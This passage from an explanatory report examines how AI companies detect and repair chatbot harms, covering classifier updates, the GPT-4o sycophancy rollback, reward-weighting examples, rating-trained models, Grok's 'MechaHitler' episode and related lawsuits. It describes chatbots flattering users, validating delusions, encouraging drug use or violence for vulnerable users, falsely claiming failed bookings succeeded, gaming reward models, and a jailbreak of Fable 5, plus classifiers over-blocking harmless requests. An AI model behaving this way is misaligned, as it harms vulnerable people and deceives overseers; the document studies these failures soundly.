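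The largest improvement, from 21.56 to 98.98, was on false claims about territory. One harmful example assumes that the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea and asks whether its hot pot now uses Korean chilli paste. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules where it sells the product, and include subverting state power and damaging the country's reputation. The score therefore measures how well the classifier learned Sangfor's definition of harm, and the same process would teach it a bad definition just as fast.

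#### False alarms

For two of the threats, the paper also gives detection and false-alarm rates, which convert into these counts.

| | Before any updates | After its own update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful gambling requests caught (of 357) | 152 | 353 |
| Harmless requests flagged in the gambling test (of 399) | 71 | 6 |
| Harmful role-play requests caught (of 1,260) | 1,227 | 1,231 |
| Harmless role-play requests flagged (of 643) | 430 | 11 |

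On role-play, the old classifier already caught nearly everything harmful, but it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless requests, such as one asking the chatbot to play a Roman fire chief evacuating a bathhouse. The F1 score of 84.1 did not show how bad this problem was. The update mostly fixed over-blocking.

The release rule has the same weakness, because it sets no separate limit on false alarms. With the new version's recall, a classifier could flag about 100 of the 643 harmless role-play requests and still score 95. The versions Sangfor released did far better than that.

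The paper gives no false-alarm rate for live traffic. The rate in the gambling test was 1.5%, and at that rate most alarms would be false on traffic where harm is rare. But ordinary messages should be easier to judge than the test cases, many of which Sangfor chose because the old classifier had got them wrong. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates the improvement, as it did in OpenAI's tests.

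The researchers also tested the final version on three sets of jailbreaks taken or rebuilt from other teams' research, and it scored 92.4 to 97.1. These sets contain no harmless requests, so false alarms can't lower the score, and the figures correspond to catching about 86% to 94% of the attacks. That is a good result for attacks the system hadn't trained on, but a determined attacker would get through by trying repeatedly.

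#### Forgetting

The classifier kept nearly all of its earlier performance. After all six updates, its score on each new threat was at most 0.6 points lower than it had been right after the update for that threat. The final version did better than the original on five of six general safety tests and 0.2 points worse on the sixth. The one noticeable dip came after the gambling update, when the score on one general test fell from 77.8 to 73.8, but later versions recovered most of the loss.

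When the team repeated all six updates with three other base models, the largest drop on a general test was 1.7 points. But the release rule compares each version only with the one before it. A classifier could lose 4 points on an old threat with every update and still pass, so a developer using this rule should also compare new versions with the best earlier one.

#### What the rebalancing adds

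Ming and colleagues tried other ways of choosing the training examples for the gambling and role-play updates. For gambling, training on all 4,000 examples gave an F1 score of 97.3, compared with 98.6 for the rebalanced set. For role-play, the scores were 98.5 and 98.4. The main benefit of rebalancing is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time in every later round.

Leaving out the easy examples noticeably lowered the gambling score, to 90.1. The paper reports a role-play score of 89.4, but its detection and false-alarm rates imply about 93.6, so the 89.4 may be a mistake. Swapping the two fractions of easy examples raised false alarms in the gambling test from 1.5% to 8.0% but slightly lowered them in the role-play test.

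Sangfor's system handles only a single request or exchange, since its customers' chatbots receive almost nothing else, so none of this would yet help the man with the street lamp.

### How Anthropic updated its filters in 2026

Anthropic's models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that it had made the model's classifiers stricter than ideal and said it aimed to reduce false alarms after launch.

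Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time.

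Anthropic then trained a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* on 1 July, the day access returned, that it blocked the technique in "over 99% of cases". When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The episode lasted 19 days, including the work with the government, so the training may have taken much less time.

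The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. An attacker who read about the new classifier would change the technique, and in Peng and colleagues' experiment, altered attacks got through more often than unaltered ones.

In August Anthropic loosened the biology classifier so that people could get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced switches to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed blocked. The drop in switches does not by itself show that the classifier became more accurate, because raising the threshold for flagging would also reduce switches. It would be more useful to compare how many dangerous requests each version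 misses.

Anthropic has also added a check in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each reply, the system gives Claude a short instruction to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at the conversation and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. The check should also improve with each new model, without a separate set of training examples.

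With Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. As in the Clio study, comparing two AI systems can't reveal harm that both miss. The assessment also comes after the reply, so it can't stop that reply from reaching the user.

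It also focuses on harmful requests, and the man with the street lamp made none. Even if Anthropic changed the instruction to cover harmful replies, the same model that praised his eye for patterns would be assessing whether that praise was harmful.

By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay. He said the company had found that the classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay in that headline is separate from the pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) explains that it will last at least six weeks and applies to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model.

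The pause raises a different problem from the repair. In June, Anthropic had a report describing one technique and could test whether the new classifier blocked it. To release a more capable model, it has to judge whether the filters will also stop techniques that nobody has reported yet.

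## What can be undone within hours, and what did the GPT-4o rollback reveal?

Even a small classifier takes most of a day to update. Editing the system prompt, switching off a feature or restoring an earlier model is faster because it requires no training. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the chatbot flatter users so heavily that they publicly ridiculed it. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the day it recognised the problem and restored an earlier version of the model about two days later.

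### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently, and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which some users get a new version while the rest keep the old one. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

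| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released the version of GPT-4o that staff called GG |
| Thursday 24 April | Began replacing it with HH |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the rollout |
| 26–27 April | Watched usage and feedback as complaints came in |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Edited the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published a long account of what had gone wrong |

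One user jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge used leaked copies of the system prompt to list the lines OpenAI had deleted. The deleted lines were instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin, who called the edit a "first fix" and blamed a system message with unintended effects.

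The prompt was only part of the problem, because HH also had new weights, as Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Editing the prompt could restrain the model's tendency to flatter but not remove it, so OpenAI replaced the whole model. It did this over a day to keep the service stable.

GG, the version OpenAI restored, also had faults. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some of the worst conversations had also begun before HH came out. Adam Raine, for example, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

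### Why the tests let it through

OpenAI's account describes four kinds of check before a release.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model's manner seemed right | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
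| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Favourable |

None of these measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec already required the models to avoid it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their tests weren't yet part of the release process. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it could show that users liked HH but not whether they had good reason to. OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test counted the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery, a model that learned to flatter them will do well in both training and the test.

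Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of that team said the version, HH, had felt off, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. In that case, the company had a warning but no procedure requiring anyone to act on it.

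OpenAI released HH because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that the company was looking at perhaps a hundred or more signals, nearly all of them good, and he thinks researchers naturally tend to trust a measurement over a gut feeling. The decision is also easier to criticise in hindsight, since outsiders don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well.

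Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people using it. Lambert disagrees, and writes that leading staff who train models' behaviour at several companies told him they weren't thinking about user retention at all. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. Both reports may be right, because the people who train a model don't necessarily choose which version to release. A company that picks the version with the most returning users can end up with a flattering one without intending to.

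OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- Staff would formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and could block the launch over a problem they couldn't measure precisely.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision.
- Volunteers would try some updates before everyone else.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

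A sycophancy test is the most concrete of these, because a bad score is harder to dismiss than a tester's unease. How well the approval rule works depends on who applies it, because managers could have blocked HH under the old process but decided that the favourable ratings mattered more.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on ratings. The change may help with flattery that people tire of after a weekend, but it would do less for the man with the street lamp, who was satisfied for two weeks. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) doubted an easy fix existed and thought that getting rid of sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models.

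### How ratings can outweigh a better reply

OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' ratings. It said this signal and other changes, including work on memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. The best evidence would come from training a second HH without the ratings, but neither account mentions OpenAI doing this.

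An invented example shows how the weights matter. Suppose the man with the street lamp asks whether his timings of the flickers contain a message. A candid reply says that they don't and asks how he has been sleeping. A flattering reply praises his eye for patterns. The main reward signal gives the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6. The approval signal, which predicts his rating, gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to approval, the total for each reply is:

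total = (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × approval

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The flattering reply ranks first once approval has more than 40% of the weight. Until then, raising the weight doesn't change which reply ranks first, so a modest increase can look harmless to the developer.

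The example also shows how two changes that pass their own tests can fail together. If the developer gives approval 30% of the weight, the candid reply still wins, by 0.79 to 0.69. If the developer leaves out the approval signal but makes the main signal more lenient, so that it gives the flattering reply 0.8 instead of 0.6, the candid reply still wins, by 1.0 to 0.8. But if the developer makes both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.83 to 0.79. OpenAI said that the changes in the April update had looked beneficial individually.

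Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a model to predict ratings and that its predictions were too easy to exploit. Reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise, and sounding warm is easier than being right. He also wonders who presses the thumbs-up button. People press thumbs-down when they are frustrated, but their reasons for pressing thumbs-up are less obvious.

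### From a small lead to a strong habit

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the rewards. In the simplest case, with only two possible replies, their result becomes:

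new odds of flattery = old odds × *e*^(β × lead)

The lead is the flattering reply's advantage in reward, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards higher rewards. In the DPO formula, β has the opposite effect, and a larger value keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. With half the weight on approval, the lead in the invented example is 0.10. If the model flattered the man 20% of the time before training, it would do so about 40% of the time after training with a β of 10, and 83% with a β of 30. If the candid reply had the higher reward, the same training would make flattery rarer.

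The researchers also checked how often the reward is higher for the wrong reply. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

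They then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they generated more replies, the chosen one was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This suggests that preference training should reduce sycophancy on most of these questions, but increase it in the large minority of cases where the people supplying the preferences, or the model trained on them, rated agreement above accuracy.

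Those reward models learned from ordinary preference data, not from ChatGPT users' ratings. Those ratings may be worse, because the same person writes the message and judges the reply. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a prominent reinforcement learning researcher, who thinks this probably causes sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues expect the same but present it as a conjecture. If it is right, a stranger who read the lamp conversation would give a more useful rating than the man himself.

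They also propose penalising any reply that endorses a user's false belief, by just enough to stop training from making the behaviour more common. In the invented example the penalty would be 0.10, which cancels the flattering reply's lead and leaves flattery at 20%. The researchers proved that this is the smallest change that works in their idealised setting, but they haven't tested it on a real model. It also requires software that can tell when a reply endorses a false belief, and such software could easily miss an endorsement like praise for someone's eye for patterns.

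### What do models learn from the people who rate them?

Meta's experiment with heart reactions (Han et al.) is the closest public equivalent to OpenAI's update. The researchers trained three versions of a model, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in each, but varying the weight on predicted hearts. They tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
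|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The largest weight is only about 23% of the total. It isn't directly comparable to the 40% in the invented example, because Meta applied each reward to a separate set of prompts.

The model had learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. That would be a serious loss in the lamp conversation, where asking about sleep is the most useful thing a chatbot could do early on.

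Han and colleagues also found that, across ten earlier models, the predicted number of hearts correlated strongly with the real number (0.95). They present this as a strength because it lets a developer forecast users' reactions before a release. But it also means a model trained to earn predicted hearts will probably do well in an A/B test that counts real ones, whether or not it has become a better assistant.

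Another team at Meta decided not to use ratings this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. A model that predicts these ratings therefore gives higher scores to long answers and pleasantries. The team kept such predictions out of reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate replies when choosing fine-tuning examples.

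Their decision was partly a response to the failure of the twelfth version, V12. One reward model, trained on conversations with real users, rated V12's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, which looked like a strong result. A second, trained on internal conversations, rated them higher in only 43.7%. When V12 reached users, their engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that V12 had learned to score well on one reward model instead of satisfying people. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

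OpenAI could use a similar comparison, because a second measure without the training signal's bias might have revealed what was wrong with HH. Meta's final test wouldn't have helped, though. Nie and colleagues counted V12 as a failure because people used it less, but people came back to HH more.

#### Vulnerable users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful replies. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated each reply, and the researchers converted each rating into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process.

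In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds. In another setting, it tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. The users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the first setting more realistic by having nearly all users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving everyone else good advice. This harm is much harder to notice than HH's flattery, because a reviewer would expect to find only one conversation with a vulnerable user in a random sample of 50.

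Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The obvious remedies were also unreliable. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. When GPT-4o-mini was used to remove harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips.

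All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had specified what the vulnerable ones would reward. The models were small, though a larger one with 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. The results show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but not that it has done so in a commercial chatbot.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence that users give potentially harmful conversations better ratings than usual. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a Claude model to find those that could distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions. The most severe kind of belief distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and the most common cause was sycophantic agreement. In some of these, the chatbot accepted technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy,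 much as the chatbot in the lamp case found messages in a faulty light.

People who rate replies may differ from those who don't, and the study didn't train a model on the ratings. But it suggests that some real users have the preference that Williams, Carroll and colleagues built into their simulated users.

### Grok's 16 hours

In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed the failure to an update to the software around Grok, not to the model's training. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the update added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning, and xAI stopped Grok from replying to posts after the instructions had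 been live for 16 hours.

A pause of this kind is the bluntest option, because it stops the harm without anyone having to understand the cause. Google had used one in 2024, when Gemini produced historically false pictures of people. xAI then tested the lines in Grok's instructions to find the cause, and blamed three. They told Grok not to worry about offending people who are "politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to go along with whatever views were already in a thread, including hatred. The company removed the outdated code and published the new system prompt.

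The instruction about tone closely resembles the line that OpenAI had deleted from ChatGPT's prompt ten weeks earlier. When a chatbot is told to match its user and that user is deluded or hateful, it may match the user's beliefs as well as their tone.

#### Doubts about xAI's explanation

xAI insisted that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that The Post Millennial reproduced. The Decoder called the explanation a "flimsy excuse" and noted that xAI publishes little about how it trains Grok.

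One reason for doubt is that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions just before the incident. According to Fortune (2025), xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. xAI's list of three harmful lines includes none of these additions.

The explanation also doesn't fit all the replies. If Grok had only been echoing other users in a thread, its replies in polite threads should have been polite, but Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Two days after the incident, before xAI gave its explanation, Czopek (2025) wrote in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok's training had probably played a part.

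Both causes could be real. The tests xAI describes can show that removing a line stops the behaviour, but not why Grok responded to that line by praising Hitler. Running the same instructions on another company's model would help answer this. If that model were merely rude, the outdated code would have been the trigger, but deleting it would have left the deeper problem in Grok's weights.

#### Prompt edits for Grok 4

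Within days xAI had to correct two other faults, this time in its new model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes the company's description of both. Grok 4 had no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web, found jokes about the earlier incident and answered "MechaHitler". When someone asked what it thought about a subject, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what Musk or xAI had said.

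xAI edited the system prompt to deal with both. It told Grok 4 not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to base its answers on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Soon afterwards the company added the words "even when asked" to the rule on identity, presumably because users had found a way round it. A comment in the prompt described the edit on Musk's views as temporary and promised "a fix to the underlying model", as The Decoder (2025) reported.

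The surname fault also shows a limit on what a company can undo. xAI had removed the outdated instructions, but thousands of people had already written about what Grok said, and a new model with a search tool could read those accounts.

Quick edits are risky because one line of text can reach every user before anyone has tested it properly. In May 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI promised tighter checks on prompt changes, but in July harmful instructions reached Grok through an update to other code.

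### When does going back work?

How much a rollback helps depends on the version it restores. Grok had been running without the outdated instructions a day earlier, so xAI could at least return to that state by removing them. OpenAI had a harder choice because GG was less flattering than HH but still too flattering, and an older version would have been worse at mathematics and coding. If a developer keeps releasing updates with the same bias, it will eventually have no recent version without that bias.

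A rollback also works only if the update caused the problem. In one harmless exception, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored replies higher if they mentioned such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but two-thirds of the goblin mentions. The habit then spread to replies that didn't use the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused the model's own writing as training data.

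The goblins built up over several releases. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, and rose again with later models. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When staff saw the same problem in the new model, they added an instruction against it to the prompt of Codex, the company's coding tool. Going back to GPT-5 would have removed most of the goblins, but also several generations of improvements.

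Someone must also notice the problem soon enough. HH flattered nearly everyone, including people who often post screenshots, and OpenAI knew within a weekend. A model that gave bad advice only to the most vulnerable 2% of users might have caused no outcry. By the time the developer had evidence of the harm, it might have released several more updates and trained new models on the old one's replies.

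Even a successful rollback doesn't erase earlier conversations. If the man had been talking to HH that weekend, the restored model would have answered his next message with all the earlier flattery still in the chat, and might have continued in the same style. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. A developer could reduce this by clearing stored notes or suggesting a new chat, although a man who thinks he has made a discovery might not want to start again.

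Finally, the developer needs to control the copies that people use. OpenAI could replace HH for everyone because it ran the model on servers it managed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues could download Llama-3-8B-Instruct and train it to encourage drug use because Meta had published the weights. If Meta had found a dangerous fault in that model, it could have released a better one and asked people to switch, but the old copies would have kept working.

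## Why can a known problem stay unfixed for months?

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for more than nine months after the April 2025 rollback, although OpenAI ran every copy on its own servers and could have withdrawn the model at any time. Engineering explains only part of a delay like that, since Sangfor can update a classifier in a day and OpenAI released its two GPT-5 versions seven weeks apart. A company also needs time to notice a problem, decide what to do about it and persuade users to give up the old model.

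### Where the time goes

The delay has seven parts: noticing the problem, accepting that it is a pattern, agreeing on the right behaviour, training, testing, releasing the new model and retiring the old ones.

How soon a company notices a problem depends a lot on which users have it. Complaints about the chatbot's flattery in April 2025 arrived within a weekend, but the company may not hear about the man with the street lamp until his sister writes in.

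Her letter describes only one unwell man, though, and staff could reasonably blame his illness for what happened. They would need more cases, or a search of other users' conversations, to accept that the chatbot has a general fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman and other OpenAI executives received puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who had had extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. On 3 October, at least six months later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 that it had retrained to handle delusions. The previous version dated from 15 August, so about a quarter of the wait fell in the seven weeks between the two. This is only a rough guide to how long the retraining took, because OpenAI may have started before August, but much of the wait probably passed before any retraining began.

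Agreeing on the right behaviour can be slow even when everyone accepts the problem. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge a suicidal user's feelings and steer them towards help, which keeps the conversation going. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, objects in a lawsuit that ChatGPT did not end the conversation, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Ending a conversation would stop ChatGPT from giving a worse reply, but it could also leave someone alone at the most dangerous moment. OpenAI decided in November 2026 that ChatGPT should be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, but the same rule might not suit people in despair.

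Testing takes longest for harms that build up slowly, because testing the reply to message 140 requires the 139 messages before it. Testing less would save time but is risky, as OpenAI's experience with HH shows. A finished fix may also have to wait for other work, because OpenAI combines many adjustments into one model.

The release itself took OpenAI two days in April 2025. But a new model doesn't help people who can still choose the old one and do. For GPT-4o, this added another six months to the delay.

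### Six problems by date

The table gives the earliest warning on public record for each problem. A blank means that the date is unknown.

| Problem | First known warning | First change | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Before 24 April 2025: testers' unease about HH | 27 April 2025: system prompt edit | 28 April 2025: rollback begins. August 2025: GPT-5 becomes the default. 13 February 2026: GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
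| ChatGPT encourages delusions | March 2025: emails to executives | August 2025: GPT-5 | 3 October 2025: retrained GPT-5 |
| ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards weaken in long chats | | September 2025: parental controls and rerouting of sensitive messages | 3 October 2025: retrained GPT-5. 2026: tests that simulate long chats |
| OpenAI doesn't report a future attacker | June 2025: account ban without a referral | | By 26 February 2026: looser referral criteria. November 2026: account pauses |
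| Character.AI's chatbots allegedly harm teenagers | October 2024: lawsuit over a death | October 2024: helpline pop-up and model changes for minors | December 2024: separate model for teenagers. 25 November 2025: no open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Meta's chatbots engage in sexual role-play with minors | April 2025: *Wall Street Journal* report | April 2025: limits on role-play for minors' accounts | August 2025: new training and fewer characters for teenagers. January 2026: announcement of a pause on teenagers' access to characters |

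The entry for long chats is blank because OpenAI did not say when it first noticed the problem. It wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, so it may have known for weeks or for years.

These cases are famous because they went badly. Problems that a company finds and fixes within a week seldom become public, so the table can't show how long a typical fix takes. It does show that companies often start with measures such as a prompt edit, a pop-up or a limit on who may use a feature, rather than with retraining. These measures can arrive months before the model improves.

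### The Raine case

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they allege that their son Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, and that it later encouraged self-harm and even instructed him in it. He died in April 2025, at 16. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. If that is right, the system had detected the danger, and the delay came from how OpenAI handled the warnings.

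On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a general statement about people in crisis. It had planned to write more after its next major update, but did so early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The company admitted that in a long exchange, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later. It also admitted that the classifiers that block harmful replies sometimes underestimated how severe the content was.

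These admissions don't establish what happened in Adam Raine's conversations. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing his death, blamed his misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But a chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a dangerous reply later, which is the failure OpenAI had described in August.

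The two weaknesses need different fixes. Adjusting a classifier's threshold can take only hours. OpenAI said it was doing this for its classifiers but gave no date for the change. Making the model reliable over hundreds of messages is harder. In September OpenAI introduced parental controls and began sending some sensitive messages to models it considered safer, and in October it released the retrained GPT-5. Its August statement also listed ideas that depend less on the model's replies, including one-click access to emergency services and messages to a trusted contact.

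#### What the courts have decided

The court rulings so far concern procedure. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raine case with 11 others so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned. During the pause, neither side could file motions to force the other to hand over evidence.

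In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the number of lawsuits had grown to 33. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who still don't know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

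What the families suing OpenAI must prove depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that it is a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under strict product liability, they wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families to prove negligence. When the company learned of a problem and how quickly it responded would then matter a great deal.

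A federal judge has let a related lawsuit against OpenAI proceed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A former tech worker killed his mother and then himself, and his family says ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The ruling doesn't decide whether the family's claims are true.

#### A death after the fixes

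The Habib lawsuit concerns conversations from the spring of 2026, several months after OpenAI's October update. The San Francisco Focal reports that the family alleges ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death through stories of ancient Stoics. Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March. In April, the family says, he asked the chatbot to help schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it complied.

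OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so he was presumably using a newer model. One alleged failure can't show how often the newer models fail, and the October update may well have prevented other failures. But if the allegations are accurate, a request that plainly implied a plan to die did not trigger the safeguards, almost eight months after OpenAI promised to strengthen them.

### Why did GPT-4o stay so long?

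OpenAI first tried to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested. Some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and others used it for creative work and found GPT-5 colder. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. It later said these subscribers wanted more time to move their work over and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

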